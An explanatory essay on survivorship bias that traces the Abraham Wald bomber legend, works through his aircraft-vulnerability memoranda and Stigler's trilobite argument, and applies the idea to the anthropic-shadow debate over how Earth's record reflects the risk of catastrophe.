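# Survivorship bias and existential risk: from Wald's bombers to the history of the Earth

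## The bomber story and the idea of survivorship bias

Survivorship bias is the mistake of treating the cases that came through some filter as a fair sample of everything that went in. An investor makes this mistake by judging mutual funds only by those still open, since the worst ones have closed. A medical researcher makes it by studying only the injured patients who lived long enough to reach a hospital. The same mistake may affect estimates of how often asteroids, giant eruptions or other disasters wipe out life, and of how likely life was to appear at all. These estimates rely on one well-studied planet, where life did appear and survive. Researchers disagree about whether this makes Earth's past look safer than it was.

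The usual introduction to the subject is a story about American bombers in the Second World War. It is partly true.

In the popular version of the story, German guns and fighters are shooting down bombers at an alarming rate in 1943. The air force wants to add armour, but a plane can carry only so much weight. Officers chart the holes on the bombers that return, find many in the fuselage and few around the engines, and decide to armour the fuselage. Abraham Wald, a mathematician at Columbia University, tells them to armour the engines instead. He explains that enemy fire lands more or less at random, so the engines must take their share of the hits, and the chart shows few holes there because the planes hit there have crashed. A McGill University page summarizes the story by saying that Wald told the military to reinforce the places without dots.

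### What the documents support

Wald did work on damaged aircraft. *Abraham Wald*, a biography on the history of mathematics site MacTutor, describes a Jewish mathematician from Cluj, now in Romania, who took his doctorate in Vienna and left Austria for the United States in the summer of 1938, after the Nazis marched in. At Columbia he joined the Statistical Research Group, which worked on military problems from 1942 to 1945 under the statistician W. Allen Wallis. Its members included the economist Milton Friedman and several leading statisticians, and about thirty young women, mostly mathematics graduates, did the computing. The group took on hundreds of questions, from the mix of ammunition in aircraft machine guns to the testing of rocket fuel.

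The scene with the officers is hard to trace to a source. The mathematician Bill Casselman tried to do so in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, written for the American Mathematical Society, and at first could find only two sources of any value, a memoir by Wallis and Wald's own memoranda.

Wald's eight memoranda date from about 1943. The Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that serves the US Navy, reprinted them in July 1980 as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*. They consist almost entirely of algebra. By Casselman's count, five of them deal with the chance that a plane survives a given number of hits, which Wald estimated from the returning planes alone. Only one addresses the question in the popular story, which part of the plane is most vulnerable. It uses an example that Wald labels hypothetical, a raid from which 359 of 400 planes return,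 and there the engines do turn out to be the most dangerous place to take a hit.

According to Casselman, Wald never says in the memoranda what the military should do with the results. This fits the habits of the Statistical Research Group, whose members answered the armed services' questions but seldom advised them on how to use the answers.

Wallis published his memoir in June 1980 in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*. He writes about Wald there mostly in connection with sequential analysis, a method of quality control that lets a tester stop as soon as the results are clear enough. He mentions aircraft damage twice, briefly, without naming Wald either time. In one mention, he says that the group devised a way to determine vulnerability from the damage that American planes had survived. In the other, he lists his own note, *Uses for Aircraft Vulnerability Figures*. If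 the group ever wrote down advice about armour, a note with that title seems a likelier place for it than Wald's equations, but Casselman did not know whether any copy still exists.

Wald does get the credit a few pages later, in Wallis's short rejoinder to comments that the journal printed in the same issue as the memoir. The economics blog Conversable Economist quotes the rejoinder at length. Wallis wrote that reviewing the group's history had reminded him of some ingenious work by Wald that had never been published. The military "was inclined to provide protection" for the parts that showed the most hits on returning planes. Wald assumed, on what Wallis called good evidence, that hits in combat were spread evenly over the aircraft. Planes hit in a vulnerable part returned less often, so the returning planes would have fewer holes in their vulnerable parts than in their sturdy ones. Wald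 then worked out how to estimate the vulnerability of each part, which Wallis defined as the chance that a hit on it destroys the plane.

So the main part of the story has a good witness, since Wallis ran the group. But he was writing some 37 years after the event, and he joked in the memoir about how little he could still recall. Casselman had not seen the rejoinder when he wrote his column. After learning of it from the statistician Stephen Stigler, he added a postscript conceding that his indignation at the internet's version had been "overblown".

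Even with the rejoinder, much of the popular version is unsupported. Wallis reports which way the military was leaning and what Wald calculated, but he does not describe a meeting at which Wald corrected officers or say that anyone moved armour as a result. *That Survivorship Bias Plane* (Liu, 2025) quotes Wallis on another story about Wald, that the authorities classified Wald's work and then took it away from him because he lacked a security clearance. Wallis called this a legend and did not expect his denial to end it.

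Wald could not settle any of this himself, because he and his wife died in a plane crash in India in 1950. His memoranda were nearly lost. When the Statistical Research Group closed its office, Wallis kept a collection of loose papers, which stayed in a box in his house in Rochester, New York, until he moved out. He took the box to Phil DePoy of the Center for Naval Analyses and asked whether anything in it was worth saving. DePoy told Casselman that he had read all of it and kept only the package of papers by Wald, which he published with light editing.

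### The plane with the red dots

Many people know the story from a picture of an aircraft seen from above, with red dots clustered on the wings, fuselage and tail and none on the engines. The picture dates from about 2005, though people sometimes take it for a wartime chart. In *Abraham Wald and the airplane diagram with red bullet holes*, Moll explains that he was then giving talks on problem solving at web conferences, knew of no picture of Wald's idea, and "hastily plotted fictitious red dots" on the outline of an aircraft that he now thinks was a cargo plane. Liu traced the image to slide 18 of a talk that Moll gave in Dallas in September 2006, and identifies the aircraft as a Douglas C-47, a military transport. Casselman, who had come across the same outline online, remarks that such planes rarely saw combat unless they strayed off their route.

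The later history of Moll's picture is on Skeptics Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. The journalist Kevin Drum used the picture in a *Mother Jones* article in 2010. In 2016 a Wikipedia contributor with the username McGeddon copied the rough pattern of dots onto a drawing of a Lockheed Ventura, a twin-engined bomber. In 2021 Martin Grandjean turned that into the clean version now in general use. Grandjean also notes that the statistician Howard Wainer had printed a simpler diagram of the same kind in 1997.

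The picture teaches the right lesson but exaggerates it. It shows no dots on the engines, which implies that every plane hit in an engine was lost. In Wald's invented raid, a single engine hit brings the plane down about two times in five, and 39 of the 202 hits on the returning planes are engine hits. A forum post, *The famous survivorship bias image is a "loose reconstruction"*, makes a similar complaint and adds that fighter pilots aimed at particular parts of a plane, which would violate the assumption that hits fall evenly. Liu objects that the picture has dots on the wing between the inner engines, which a German-language teaching poster of 1943 marks as the most sensitive part of the B-24 bomber because the fuel tanks were there.

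The point about where pilots aimed matters more than the misplaced dots. A part of the plane may show few holes because hits there are fatal or because the enemy seldom hits it, and returning planes look the same either way. Wald wrote that the damage on the survivors is not enough to work out both where the shots fell and how deadly they were. He needed another source for the pattern of fire, and proposed test firing with dummy bullets as one way to get it.

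### Stigler's trilobites

The same ambiguity arose in 1989 in the study of trilobites, armoured sea creatures that lived hundreds of millions of years ago and were distant relatives of horseshoe crabs. Some trilobite fossils are missing pieces from the edge of the shell and show signs that the wound had healed. Loren Babcock and Richard Robison of the University of Kansas examined 158 trilobites with healed injuries. About 70 percent of the scars they attributed to predators were on the right side, according to *Trilobite scars are key to tracing origin of handedness*, a news article on the work. They proposed in *Nature* that the predators had preferred to attack from the right.

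The idea is less odd than it sounds. Cobb (2009), a post on a biology blog, mentions scale-eating fish in Lake Tanganyika that come in left-handed and right-handed types, each attacking a particular side of its prey.

*Nature* published two replies that May. One was from Stephen Stigler, who had heard about Wald's work on aircraft from Wallis and from his own father, the economist George Stigler, who had belonged to the Statistical Research Group. Stigler suggested that predators might have bitten both sides equally often, and that more of the animals bitten on the right had "survived to join Babcock and Robison's sample". A bite on the left could have been deadlier if a trilobite's organs were arranged unevenly inside the shell. Sketchplanations' *Survivorship bias* reproduces the passage in which he compared this with wartime planes. In his version the planes are fighters, the military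 is already considering armour for the most heavily hit parts, and "statisticians" point out the fallacy. He adds that the most vulnerable part of all, the pilot's head, was "without serious scar" on the planes that returned. Casselman thinks this letter may be the source of the later popular versions.

Stigler's argument depends on the fact that a shell can grow back over a wound only while the animal is alive. Fossils with healed injuries are therefore evidence only of attacks that trilobites survived. Twice as many healed scars on the right could mean twice as many attacks on that side, equal attacks with twice the chance of surviving one on the right, or some mixture of the two. Counting more healed scars would give a more precise ratio but would not separate these explanations.

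Cobb, writing twenty years after the exchange, thought that Stigler's letter had been the last word so far. Babcock went on reading the scars as a sign of behaviour in the predators, the trilobites or both. Bicknell, Smith and Hopkins (2024), in *An Atlas of Malformed Trilobites from North American Repositories Part 2*, retested the 1989 counts. The excess on the right was statistically significant for trilobites of the Cambrian, the earliest period in which they lived (p = 0.001), but not for later ones (p = 0.12). They also tested two Cambrian species separately. In one, 75 percent of the injuries from predators were on the right, and in the other 67 percent, but with so few specimens chance could account for both. The lopsidedness seems to be real in the pooled Cambrian data, but whether it came from the predators or from the survival of their prey is as open as it was in 1989.

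Bicknell and colleagues found a clearer case of missing victims when they looked at body size. They used 229 specimens of a single species, *Elrathia kingii*, all from a 1.5-metre band of rock in Utah. Four had injuries or other deformities, and to these they added eight deformed specimens from earlier publications. Nearly all of the twelve were among the largest animals, and none was a juvenile. Small trilobites may have had few accidents, but Bicknell and colleagues think it more likely that they did not survive them, and call the pattern survivorship bias. They also considered whether the young healed so completely that no trace remained, but they think not, because no small cast-off shells with injuries have turned up either. The rock band supplied only four of the deformed animals, though, and large trilobites had also lived longer and so had more time to get hurt. Scars are also missing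 from particular parts of the body. According to *Injuries and molting interference in a trilobite from the Cambrian*, predators' marks turn up mainly on the edges of the thorax and tail. Attacks on the head were more often fatal, which seems to put the head in much the same position as Stigler's pilot.

### Terms for the rest of the argument

A *selection effect* is a distortion that arises because the way someone gathers data includes some cases and excludes others. For example, a telephone survey may reach only people who answer calls from strangers. *Survivorship bias* is the selection effect that occurs when a researcher can examine only the cases that survived some danger. The term also refers to the error this causes. The danger can be something other than death, such as the closure of a mutual fund.

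Suppose that 100 funds open in the same year. Fifty of them earn 8 percent a year and fifty earn 2 percent, so the average is 5 percent. Over the next ten years, 35 of the weak funds close and so do 5 of the strong ones. A directory of the funds still open at the end of the decade will list 45 strong funds and 15 weak ones, with an average return of 6.5 percent. Every entry is accurate, but the average is 1.5 percentage points higher than the expected return of a fund opened that year.

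The directory can also mislead in a way that involves *likelihood*, the probability that a hypothesis gives to the evidence. Evidence favours the hypotheses that make it more probable. An investor who does not know how often funds close might weigh two hypotheses, a safe market in which 10 percent close within ten years and a harsh one in which 40 percent do. If she picked a fund at random on opening day and it is still open ten years later, its survival favours the safe market by a ratio of 1.5 to 1, because the probability of survival was 0.9 in a safe market and 0.6 in a harsh one.

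A newcomer who picks the same fund out of the directory also sees that it has lasted ten years. But the directory lists only funds that have survived, so he was certain to find a survivor whether the market was safe or harsh, and he has learned nothing about how often funds close. The first investor knows the same fact about the same fund, but it is evidence for her because she could have picked a fund that failed.

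Discussing the same problem for whole species and planets requires two more terms. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential, so a collapse from which civilisation could never recover would count even if some people survived. An *extinction rate* is the chance per unit of time that a species, or all life on a planet, dies out. A species with a constant extinction rate of one in a million per year lasts a million years on average.

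We cannot estimate our own species' extinction rate from its history the way an engineer estimates a failure rate from tests, because any species that studies its past will find that it has survived so far. Some writers conclude that the worst catastrophes are missing from Earth's record much as the lost bombers were missing from the airfield, an idea known as the anthropic shadow. Others deny that anything relevant is missing. They disagree partly over whether a person looking back at Earth's history is like an investor who picked a fund on the day it opened, or like a newcomer reading a directory that lists only the surviving funds.

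## How Wald estimated the damage on planes that never returned

Unlike the newcomer with the directory of surviving funds, Wald knew how many planes had set out. Nobody has the equivalent figure for planets. Wald's memoranda start from the number of planes that took part in a raid and a tally of those that returned, sorted by how many hits each had taken. The difference between the two totals is the number of planes lost. Nothing else was known about the lost planes, since nobody could count the holes in a bomber that had crashed in Germany.

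Wald wanted to estimate the chance that a plane survives a hit. He could not get it directly from the holes on returning planes, because those planes had survived every hit counted. To simplify the problem, he assumed that only enemy fire brings planes down, so a plane with no hits always returns. Until the sixth memorandum, he also assumed that the raid was large enough for chance not to affect the totals. His worked examples use made-up figures.

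### An imaginary raid with dummy bullets

Let a₀ be the share of all planes sent out that return with no hits, a₁ the share that return with one hit, and so on. Let q₁ be the chance that a plane survives its first hit, q₂ the chance that it survives a second hit after surviving the first, and so on. A plane then survives three hits with probability q₁q₂q₃. Wald knew the a's from the tally and wanted to estimate the q's.

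Wald imagined the same raid with the enemy firing dummy bullets that mark planes without harming them. Every plane would return, so someone could count the marks on all of them. A share b₂ of the planes would have exactly two marks. If the bullets had been real, each of those planes would have survived with probability q₁q₂, so the share that really returns with two hits is a₂ = b₂q₁q₂, which gives b₂ = a₂/(q₁q₂). If half of the planes survive two hits, for example, each plane that returns with two hits represents itself and one that did not return.

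The same step works for any number of hits. Planes with no marks are the same planes in both raids, so b₀ = a₀. Every plane has some number of marks, so all the b's add up to 1, and therefore

a₁/q₁ + a₂/(q₁q₂) + a₃/(q₁q₂q₃) + … = 1 − a₀

The right-hand side is the share of planes that took at least one hit. The sum on the left stops at the largest number of hits on any returning plane. No plane can have taken more hits than that, because Wald assumed a raid so large that a few such planes would have returned.

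Casselman finds the dummy bullets "a bit obscure" and reaches the same equation by counting. A plane that survives its second hit either goes home with two holes or takes a third hit. So the number of planes that take a second hit, multiplied by q₂, equals the number that return with two holes plus the number that take a third. Writing an equation like this for each hit, then substituting downwards from the highest, gives Wald's equation. Counting also removes the worry that a damaged bomber might drop out of formation and attract more fire than it would have after a dummy hit in the imaginary raid. The count includes only hits that really happened, so it holds either way. Wald similarly noted in his seventh memorandum that his results still hold as plain arithmetic if the q's stand for the fractions of planes that survived each hit in one particular raid.

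### Four hundred planes, twenty missing

One equation cannot fix five unknown q's. In the first memorandum Wald therefore assumed that earlier hits do not weaken a plane, so that every hit carries the same chance of survival, q. His example is a raid by 400 planes, of which 320 return untouched, 32 with one hit, 20 with two, 4 with three, 2 with four and 2 with five. That makes 380 planes, and 20 are missing. The equation becomes

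0.08/q + 0.05/q² + 0.01/q³ + 0.005/q⁴ + 0.005/q⁵ = 0.20

If q were 1, the left side would be 0.15, the share of planes that returned with damage. It has to equal 0.20, because the 60 planes that returned with damage and the 20 that did not return must all have been hit, which makes 80 of the 400. Lowering q makes every term larger, and the sum reaches 0.20 only at q = 0.851. Each hit therefore has about a 15 percent chance of bringing down the plane.

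Given q, we can estimate how many planes went down after each hit. Eighty planes took a first hit, and 14.9 percent of them, about 12, went down. Of the 68 still flying, 32 returned with one hit, so the other 36 took a second.

| Hit | Planes that took it | Planes it brought down | Planes that went home with that many hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 80.0 | 11.9 | 32 |
| 2nd | 36.1 | 5.4 | 20 |
| 3rd | 10.7 | 1.6 | 4 |
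| 4th | 5.1 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 5th | 2.4 | 0.4 | 2 |

Apart from rounding, the losses add up to 20 planes, the missing 5 percent, because Wald chose q to make them do so. The calculation also shows that most of the missing planes went down at the first hit, and that the 20 planes took about 32 hits in all, 12 of which did not bring them down. Nobody could examine the planes that took those 12 hits. Comparing only the 102 hits on returning planes with the 20 fatal hits would leave them out, and would put the chance of surviving a hit at 0.836.

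Wald compares this raid with another in which 30 percent of the planes return untouched, 50 percent return damaged and 20 percent are lost, four times the earlier loss rate. Yet q is 0.87, almost the same as before. The planes in the second raid are no more fragile, but they take far more hits, with 70 percent struck at least once against 20 percent in the first raid. A loss rate depends on both how often planes are hit and how well they withstand hits, and Wald's equation separates the two.

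### Where the hits were fatal

The method so far does not account for where a plane is hit. The fifth memorandum addresses this with another raid of 400 planes, of which 359 return: 240 with no hits, 68 with one, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. The same equation gives a 0.85 chance of surviving a hit.

Wald then used two more shares for each part of the plane. The first, γ (gamma), is the part's share of all hits, including hits on planes that never return. The second, δ (delta), is its share of the holes in returning planes. If hits on every part were equally dangerous, the two would be equal. If a part's share of the holes is smaller than its share of the hits, hits there must be bringing planes down.

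To see how the two shares combine, take 1,000 hits spread over the planes of this raid. By area, the engines make up 35 of the plane's 130 square feet, so about 269 of the hits land on them. Of the 1,000 hits, planes survive 850. On returning planes 39 of 202 holes are in the engines, or 19.3 percent, and 19.3 percent of 850 is 164. So 269 hits land on engines and planes survive 164 of them, which gives a survival chance of 0.61. In symbols, for part i,

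q(i) = (δ(i)/γ(i)) × q

and for the engines this is (0.193/0.269) × 0.85 = 0.61.

| Part | Share of area (γ) | Holes on returning planes | Share of holes (δ) | Chance of surviving a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 0.269 | 39 | 0.193 | 0.61 |
| Fuselage | 0.346 | 78 | 0.386 | 0.95 |
| Fuel system | 0.154 | 31 | 0.154 | 0.85 |
| Everything else | 0.231 | 54 | 0.267 | 0.98 |

The fuselage has twice as many holes as the engines and is far safer to be hit in. But the number of holes alone does not rank the parts by danger. The fuel system has the fewest holes, 31, yet a hit there is less dangerous than a hit to the engines, because the fuel system is small and would be expected to have few holes. On these figures the engines account for about 105 of every 150 fatal hits, so a designer with a little spare armour would put it on the engines.

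The formula also assumes that hits are independent, so a hit on the fuselage is no more dangerous after a hit on an engine than before one. Wald needed this assumption to pool all 202 holes. His more general version drops it and uses the chance of surviving each combination of hits, but that requires a count of returning planes for every combination, and most of those counts would be at or near zero after a single raid.

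### What the returning planes cannot settle

Everything in the last table depends on γ, which did not and could not come from the returning planes. Wald explained why with an example of a plane that has only two parts. If every hole on the returning planes is in part A, bullets may never strike part B, or they may strike it often and bring down every plane they hit there. The returning planes would look the same in both cases, however many there were.

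In the raid of 400 planes, the data from the returning planes determine only the product of two unknowns, the share of hits that land on the engines and a plane's chance of surviving an engine hit. That product is 0.164. The 202 holes in the returning planes are equally consistent with three different cases. If 27 percent of hits land on the engines, the chance of survival is 0.61. If only 19 percent do, it is 0.85, and the engines are no more fragile than the average part. If gunners aimed for the engines and half their hits landed there, it is 0.33.

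γ could be measured by test firing with dummy bullets, which would carry out the imaginary raid for real, and Wald thought it might also be worked out from the spread of the guns' fire. In his example he used each part's share of the plane's area as the attacker sees it. The memoranda assume evenly spread hits only as a convenience for that example, and they do not describe the "good evidence" for even spread that Wallis remembered. Wald warned that each part's exposed area changes with the angle of attack, which may change during the fight.

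Wald's seventh memorandum covers the case where γ is completely unknown. Even then, one can often find a lower limit on the chance of surviving a hit to a given part by assuming that hits to that part caused every loss. Suppose, for simplicity, that the 39 engine holes were on 39 different planes. The raid lost 41 planes. If engine hits brought down all of them, then 39 of the 80 planes hit in the engines survived, or 0.49. So the chance of surviving an engine hit is at least 0.49, wherever the gunners were aiming. There is no matching upper limit, because hits elsewhere might have brought down all 41 planes and engine hits might be harmless.

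Wald expected the lower limit to be well above zero when a part is hit fairly often and the plane often survives. For a part with no holes, the limit is zero, so the returning planes give no information about the danger of a hit there. The clean engines in the picture with the red dots are an example.

### Using the toughest part as a yardstick

Casselman counts only one memorandum on the vulnerability of particular parts, but the eighth and last also covers a harder version of the problem. Bombers faced several kinds of weapon at once, and Wald thought nobody would know in what proportions the enemy used them. But someone who knows the direction a weapon fires from can work out which parts it is likely to hit.

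In the example, 634 planes attack a target and 32 fail to return. The others come back with 399 hits: 294 from anti-aircraft shells (flak), 50 from 20-millimetre cannon on enemy aircraft and 55 from machine guns. Wald assumed that flak arrives from below and in front, at 45 degrees, while cannon and machine guns fire head-on. From those angles, the engines make up 9 percent of the target for flak and 25 percent for cannon. Seven of the 50 cannon hits, or 14 percent, are in the engines. That is less than the 25 percent expected from head-on fire but more than the 9 percent expected at the flak's angle, so a mistake about direction could reverse the conclusion about how vulnerable the engines are.

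Wald got around the unknown proportions by looking for a part of the plane where a hit hardly matters. The engines, the fuel system and the forward fuselage with the pilots are all sensitive, and he grouped everything else together. This remainder has 30.6 percent of the head-on area but 18 of the 50 cannon holes found on returning planes, or 36 percent. If cannon hits there never bring a plane down, then those 18 are all the hits it took, and they should be 30.6 percent of all cannon hits, including those on lost planes. That makes about 59 hits, of which planes survived 50. Based on area, about 14.6 of the 59 should have struck engines, but only 7 were found there, so a plane survives a cannon hit to the engine a little less than half the time.

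No part of a bomber is completely invulnerable, so the figure is slightly too high. Wald corrected the figures for all three weapons by a common factor of about 0.97, chosen to match the overall chance of surviving a hit in this raid, 0.93. A common factor is right only if the toughest part is equally resistant to each weapon. Wald thought the error was "perhaps not serious".

In Wald's hypothetical data, the chance that a hit brings down a plane depends heavily on the weapon and the area hit. A cannon shell in the engine area brings the plane down 53 percent of the time, and a machine-gun bullet in the forward fuselage does so 19 percent of the time. Flak accounts for most of the hits, but an average flak hit brings the plane down only 4.5 percent of the time. Wald added that such conclusions "can be used as guides for locating protective armor" and for predicting the losses of a future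 mission. This is the closest the memoranda come to the advice in the popular story, and it doesn't name any aircraft.

The 53 percent estimate also depends on just seven cannon holes in the engines of returning planes, and Wald ignored chance variation in this example. If ten of the engine holes had come from cannon, with everything else the same, the estimate would have been about 34 percent.

### Ranges instead of single answers

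The assumption that the q's are equal is the least realistic part of the method, since a plane with four holes is presumably in worse shape than a new one. In the second, third and fourth memoranda, Wald worked out what still holds without it. He assumed only that each further hit is at least as dangerous as the one before. Many sets of q's then satisfy the equation, so he looked for the worst case consistent with the tally. For the first raid, in which 20 of 400 planes went missing, he obtained these figures.

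| Hits taken | Chance of surviving them if hits do not weaken a plane | Lowest possible chance if they may |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.851 | 0.851 |
| 2 | 0.724 | 0.721 |
| 3 | 0.616 | 0.517 |
| 4 | 0.524 | 0.282 |
| 5 | 0.446 | 0.091 |

The last figure is easy to check. Two planes came back with five hits. In the worst case, the first four hits never do any harm and the fifth accounts for all 20 missing planes, so 2 of the 22 planes hit five times survive. This is highly implausible for real aircraft, but it is consistent with the data. The limits for intermediate numbers of hits take much more algebra, and Wald devoted the third memorandum to a shortcut.

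The first row is more reassuring. If damage accumulates, the simple calculation attributes some losses to first hits that later hits caused, so its estimate of 85 percent is a lower bound on an undamaged plane's chance of surviving its first hit. The assumption hardly matters for two hits, but by five it changes the answer by a factor of almost five. Most planes in this raid took no more than two hits, so we can learn a good deal about light damage from the data but very little about heavy damage.

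A stronger assumption gives a narrower range. In the fourth memorandum Wald supposed that we know roughly how fast a plane deteriorates, for example that the chance of surviving each hit is between 80 and 90 percent of the chance of surviving the one before. He applied this to a raid that loses 9 percent of its planes. The chance of surviving one hit lies between 0.844 and 0.974, the chance of surviving three between 0.426 and 0.480, and the chance of surviving five between 0.094 and 0.149. Even the estimate for five hits now has both a lower and an upper limit, but these narrower ranges are only as reliable as the assumed 80 and 90 percent.

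Chance adds another range of uncertainty, because in a raid of a few hundred planes, slightly different luck would have brought a few more or fewer home. In the sixth memorandum, Wald again assumes equal q's and considers 500 planes, of which 400 return untouched, 75 return with between one and five hits, and 25 are missing. He estimates q at 0.850. To measure the effect of chance on this estimate, he treated the planes that would have taken a given number of dummy hits as a fixed group, with each plane having the same probability of surviving. The left side of his equation then varies around 0.20 with a standard deviation of about 0.012. Solving the equation again with 0.176 and 0.224 on the right, roughly two standard deviations either way, gives 95 percent limits for q of 0.912 and 0.801. The 99 percent limits are 0.935 and 0.787.

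For a raid of 500 planes, the estimated chance that a hit brings down a plane is between 9 and 20 percent. This range accounts only for random variation. It is still based on the assumption that hits do not weaken a plane, and Wald did not calculate a range that also allows for the possibility that they do.

### Later readings, and how far the method bends

Analysts used Wald's method while his memoranda were out of print. In the covering memo to the 1980 reprint, DePoy wrote that they had applied it to data from the Korean and Vietnam Wars and that it was still relevant.

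Most statisticians probably know Wald's report through Marc Mangel and Francisco Samaniego's *Abraham Wald's Work on Aircraft Survivability*, published in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 1984. Mangel told Casselman that DePoy had asked him in about 1981 for a publishable version of the report, in time for the fortieth anniversary of the navy's Operations Evaluation Group. Casselman calls the paper a "very valuable guide" to a text so technical that popular writers apologise for showing a page of it. He works through the raid of 400 planes as Mangel and Samaniego present it, and repeats their advice to try the problem alone first, since most people who do find a far more complicated solution than Wald's.

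In *Gone with the Planes*, Fe (2022) also credits the two with making Wald readable, and sees the memoranda as anticipating the economist Charles Manski's work on *partial identification*, the practice of reporting the whole range of answers that the data and the stated assumptions allow when they do not determine a single one. The description fits the table of worst cases above, and fits the lower limit for engines with unknown gunners even better. Together with the number of planes sent, the returning planes reveal the average danger of a hit quite well, so Fe goes too far in saying the central insight was that they revealed little about vulnerability. Estimating the danger of a hit in a particular place does require outside information.

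Mangel and Samaniego also wrote a manuscript, unpublished as of 1984, on how far the estimator goes wrong when its assumptions fail. One assumption, that enemy fire accounts for every loss, is simple to test with Wald's own examples. If 5 of the 20 planes missing from the first raid had engine failure or ran out of fuel without taking a hit, then only 75 planes took hits, and the equation gives q = 0.881 instead of 0.851. The estimated danger per hit drops from 15 percent to 12. Counting accidents as losses to enemy fire therefore makes bullets look deadlier than they are, by a moderate amount in this case.

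In the formula for a single part, q multiplies every part's figure equally, so an error in q changes the figures but not their order. Only a mistake about where the hits fall can change which part comes out as the most dangerous.

The data on separate parts of the plane can also be used to check how many planes were lost to accidents rather than hits. In the raid with 41 missing planes, the least vulnerable area has 23.1 percent of the surface and 26.7 percent of the holes. The chance of surviving a hit there cannot exceed 1, so by the formula q cannot exceed 0.231/0.267, or about 0.86. Wald derived this ceiling in general form in the fifth memorandum. Putting 0.86 back into the main equation accounts for about 35 of the 41 losses, so at most about six of the missing planes could have gone down without being hit. This holds only if the areas are right and luck has not distorted the 54 holes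 involved.

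## The view that Earth's record understates the risk of catastrophe

In the argument for an anthropic shadow, planets correspond to Wald's bombers. A plane that returned corresponds to a planet with observers, and the holes in the plane correspond to impact craters and the remains of giant eruptions. A plane that crashed corresponds to a planet where a catastrophe killed everything, or killed so much that observers never evolved. If the analogy holds, a geologist who estimates the risk of catastrophe from the traces on an inhabited planet makes the same mistake as an officer who estimates the danger to bombers from the holes in returning planes.

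The comparison is helpful, but Wald had information that we lack. Suppose that in his first example he had known about the 380 planes that landed, 60 of them with holes, but not that 400 had set out. If planes always survive a hit, then 380 set out and none were lost. If they survive each hit half the time, his equation implies that 592 set out and 212 were lost. Both answers are consistent with the 380 planes that landed. We similarly don't know how many planets ever had life or how many of those lost it.

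Wald also had hundreds of survivors to examine, so one lucky plane could not distort his results much, whereas we have only one planet. He was not aboard the planes he studied, so if the enemy had shot down every plane in the raid, he would still have been there to record the loss. We are more like the crew of a plane in flight, who can count the holes around them only because the plane is still flying. This makes the problem an *observation selection effect*, a selection effect that arises because data can be gathered only where there are observers to gather them.

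The idea is older than Wald. In 1686 the French writer Bernard de Fontenelle asked why comets' orbits are steeply tilted to those of the planets. He answered that if comets moved in the same plane as the planets, collisions would be too frequent for the inhabitants to survive. The astronomer Milan Ćirković restates this in *On the First Anthropic Argument in Astrobiology*, saying that of all the possible arrangements of planets and comets, only those with few collisions contain observers. Astronomers now have a physical explanation for the tilted orbits, since many comets come from a roughly spherical cloud far beyond the planets, but Fontenelle's reasoning can also be applied to how often catastrophes happen.

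### The model with P and Q

Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, reduced the argument to two probabilities. P is the chance that a certain kind of catastrophe happens in some stretch of the past, and Q is the chance that our ancestors survive it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, used the same model and gave the idea its name. Their example is an eruption on the scale of Toba, a volcano in Sumatra that erupted about 74,000 years ago. They suppose that such an eruption has an even chance of happening in a million years of human evolution (P = 0.5) and that humans have a one in ten chance of surviving it (Q = 0.1).

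Suppose the eruption happens on 500 of 1,000 planets like ours, and people survive on 50 of those. People also survive on the 500 planets where it doesn't happen, so 550 planets still have people on them. They can find traces of the eruption on only 50 of these planets, or 9.1 percent, even though the true chance of the eruption was 50 percent.

Bayes's formula, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result. The evidence here is only that we exist:

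probability that the catastrophe happened, given that we exist = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The top line is the chance that the catastrophe happened and people survived it. The bottom line adds the chance that it never happened, 1 − P, to give the total chance that there are people now. Ćirković divides the true probability P by this result and calls the ratio the overconfidence parameter, written η (eta):

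η = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

With the eruption figures, η is 0.55/0.1, or 5.5. Ćirković and his co-authors take this to mean that the real probability of such an event is 5.5 times our initial estimate.

| Chance of surviving (Q) | η when P = 0.01 | η when P = 0.5 | η when P = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 50.5 | 10.9 |
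| 0.001 | 990 | 500.5 | 100.9 |

The ratio η can never exceed 1/Q, so if people survive a type of catastrophe half the time, the record understates its probability by a factor of two at most, however rare it is. The ratio is large only for catastrophes that people would almost never survive, and the effect is strongest when these are also rare. As Q approaches zero, η grows without limit. No inhabited planet has a record of a catastrophe that always kills everyone, however common such catastrophes are. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should not trust estimates based on history for such events at all.

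They apply this to an argument about particle colliders. Some physicists have worried that a very high-energy collision could tip empty space into a lower energy state, and that this change would spread and destroy everything it reached. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees replied that cosmic rays hit the Earth and the Moon at far higher energies than any collider could produce, and that both have lasted about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues object that Q is zero for this disaster, so anyone alive to check will find the Earth and the Moon intact, whatever the risk. They find the same mistake in a 2008 safety study for the Large Hadron Collider. But they accept Hut and Rees's other point that people will cause far fewer such collisions than nature does.

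A planet's history contains many chances for disaster, so Ćirković and colleagues also divide the past into N periods. Each period has a chance α (alpha) of a disaster, and each disaster has a chance β (beta) of being fatal, so β corresponds to 1 − Q. The probability that there are observers who find k disasters in their past is

C(N, k) × α^k × (1 − α)^(N − k) × (1 − β)^k

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the N periods have disasters. The next two factors are the chances that disasters happen in those periods and not in the others, and the last is the chance that none of the disasters is fatal. With four periods, and with α at 0.5 and β at 0.9 as in the eruption example, only about 9 percent of worlds have observers at the end, and these observers find an average of 0.36 disasters in their record. If disasters were never fatal, the average would be 2. The ratio between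 the two averages is again 5.5.

The argument so far goes from a fixed true rate to what survivors will find. Someone with a record has to reason in the other direction, from the disasters found to the rate. Ćirković and colleagues also address this problem, initially assuming that all values of α and β are equally probable. Their formula lowers the average value of β from 0.5 to 0.25 if observers find two disasters in four periods, because people would be unlikely to survive two very deadly disasters. The most probable value of α is then 0.5, which matches the frequency in the record, with no correction for missing worlds. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no such correction is needed in general.

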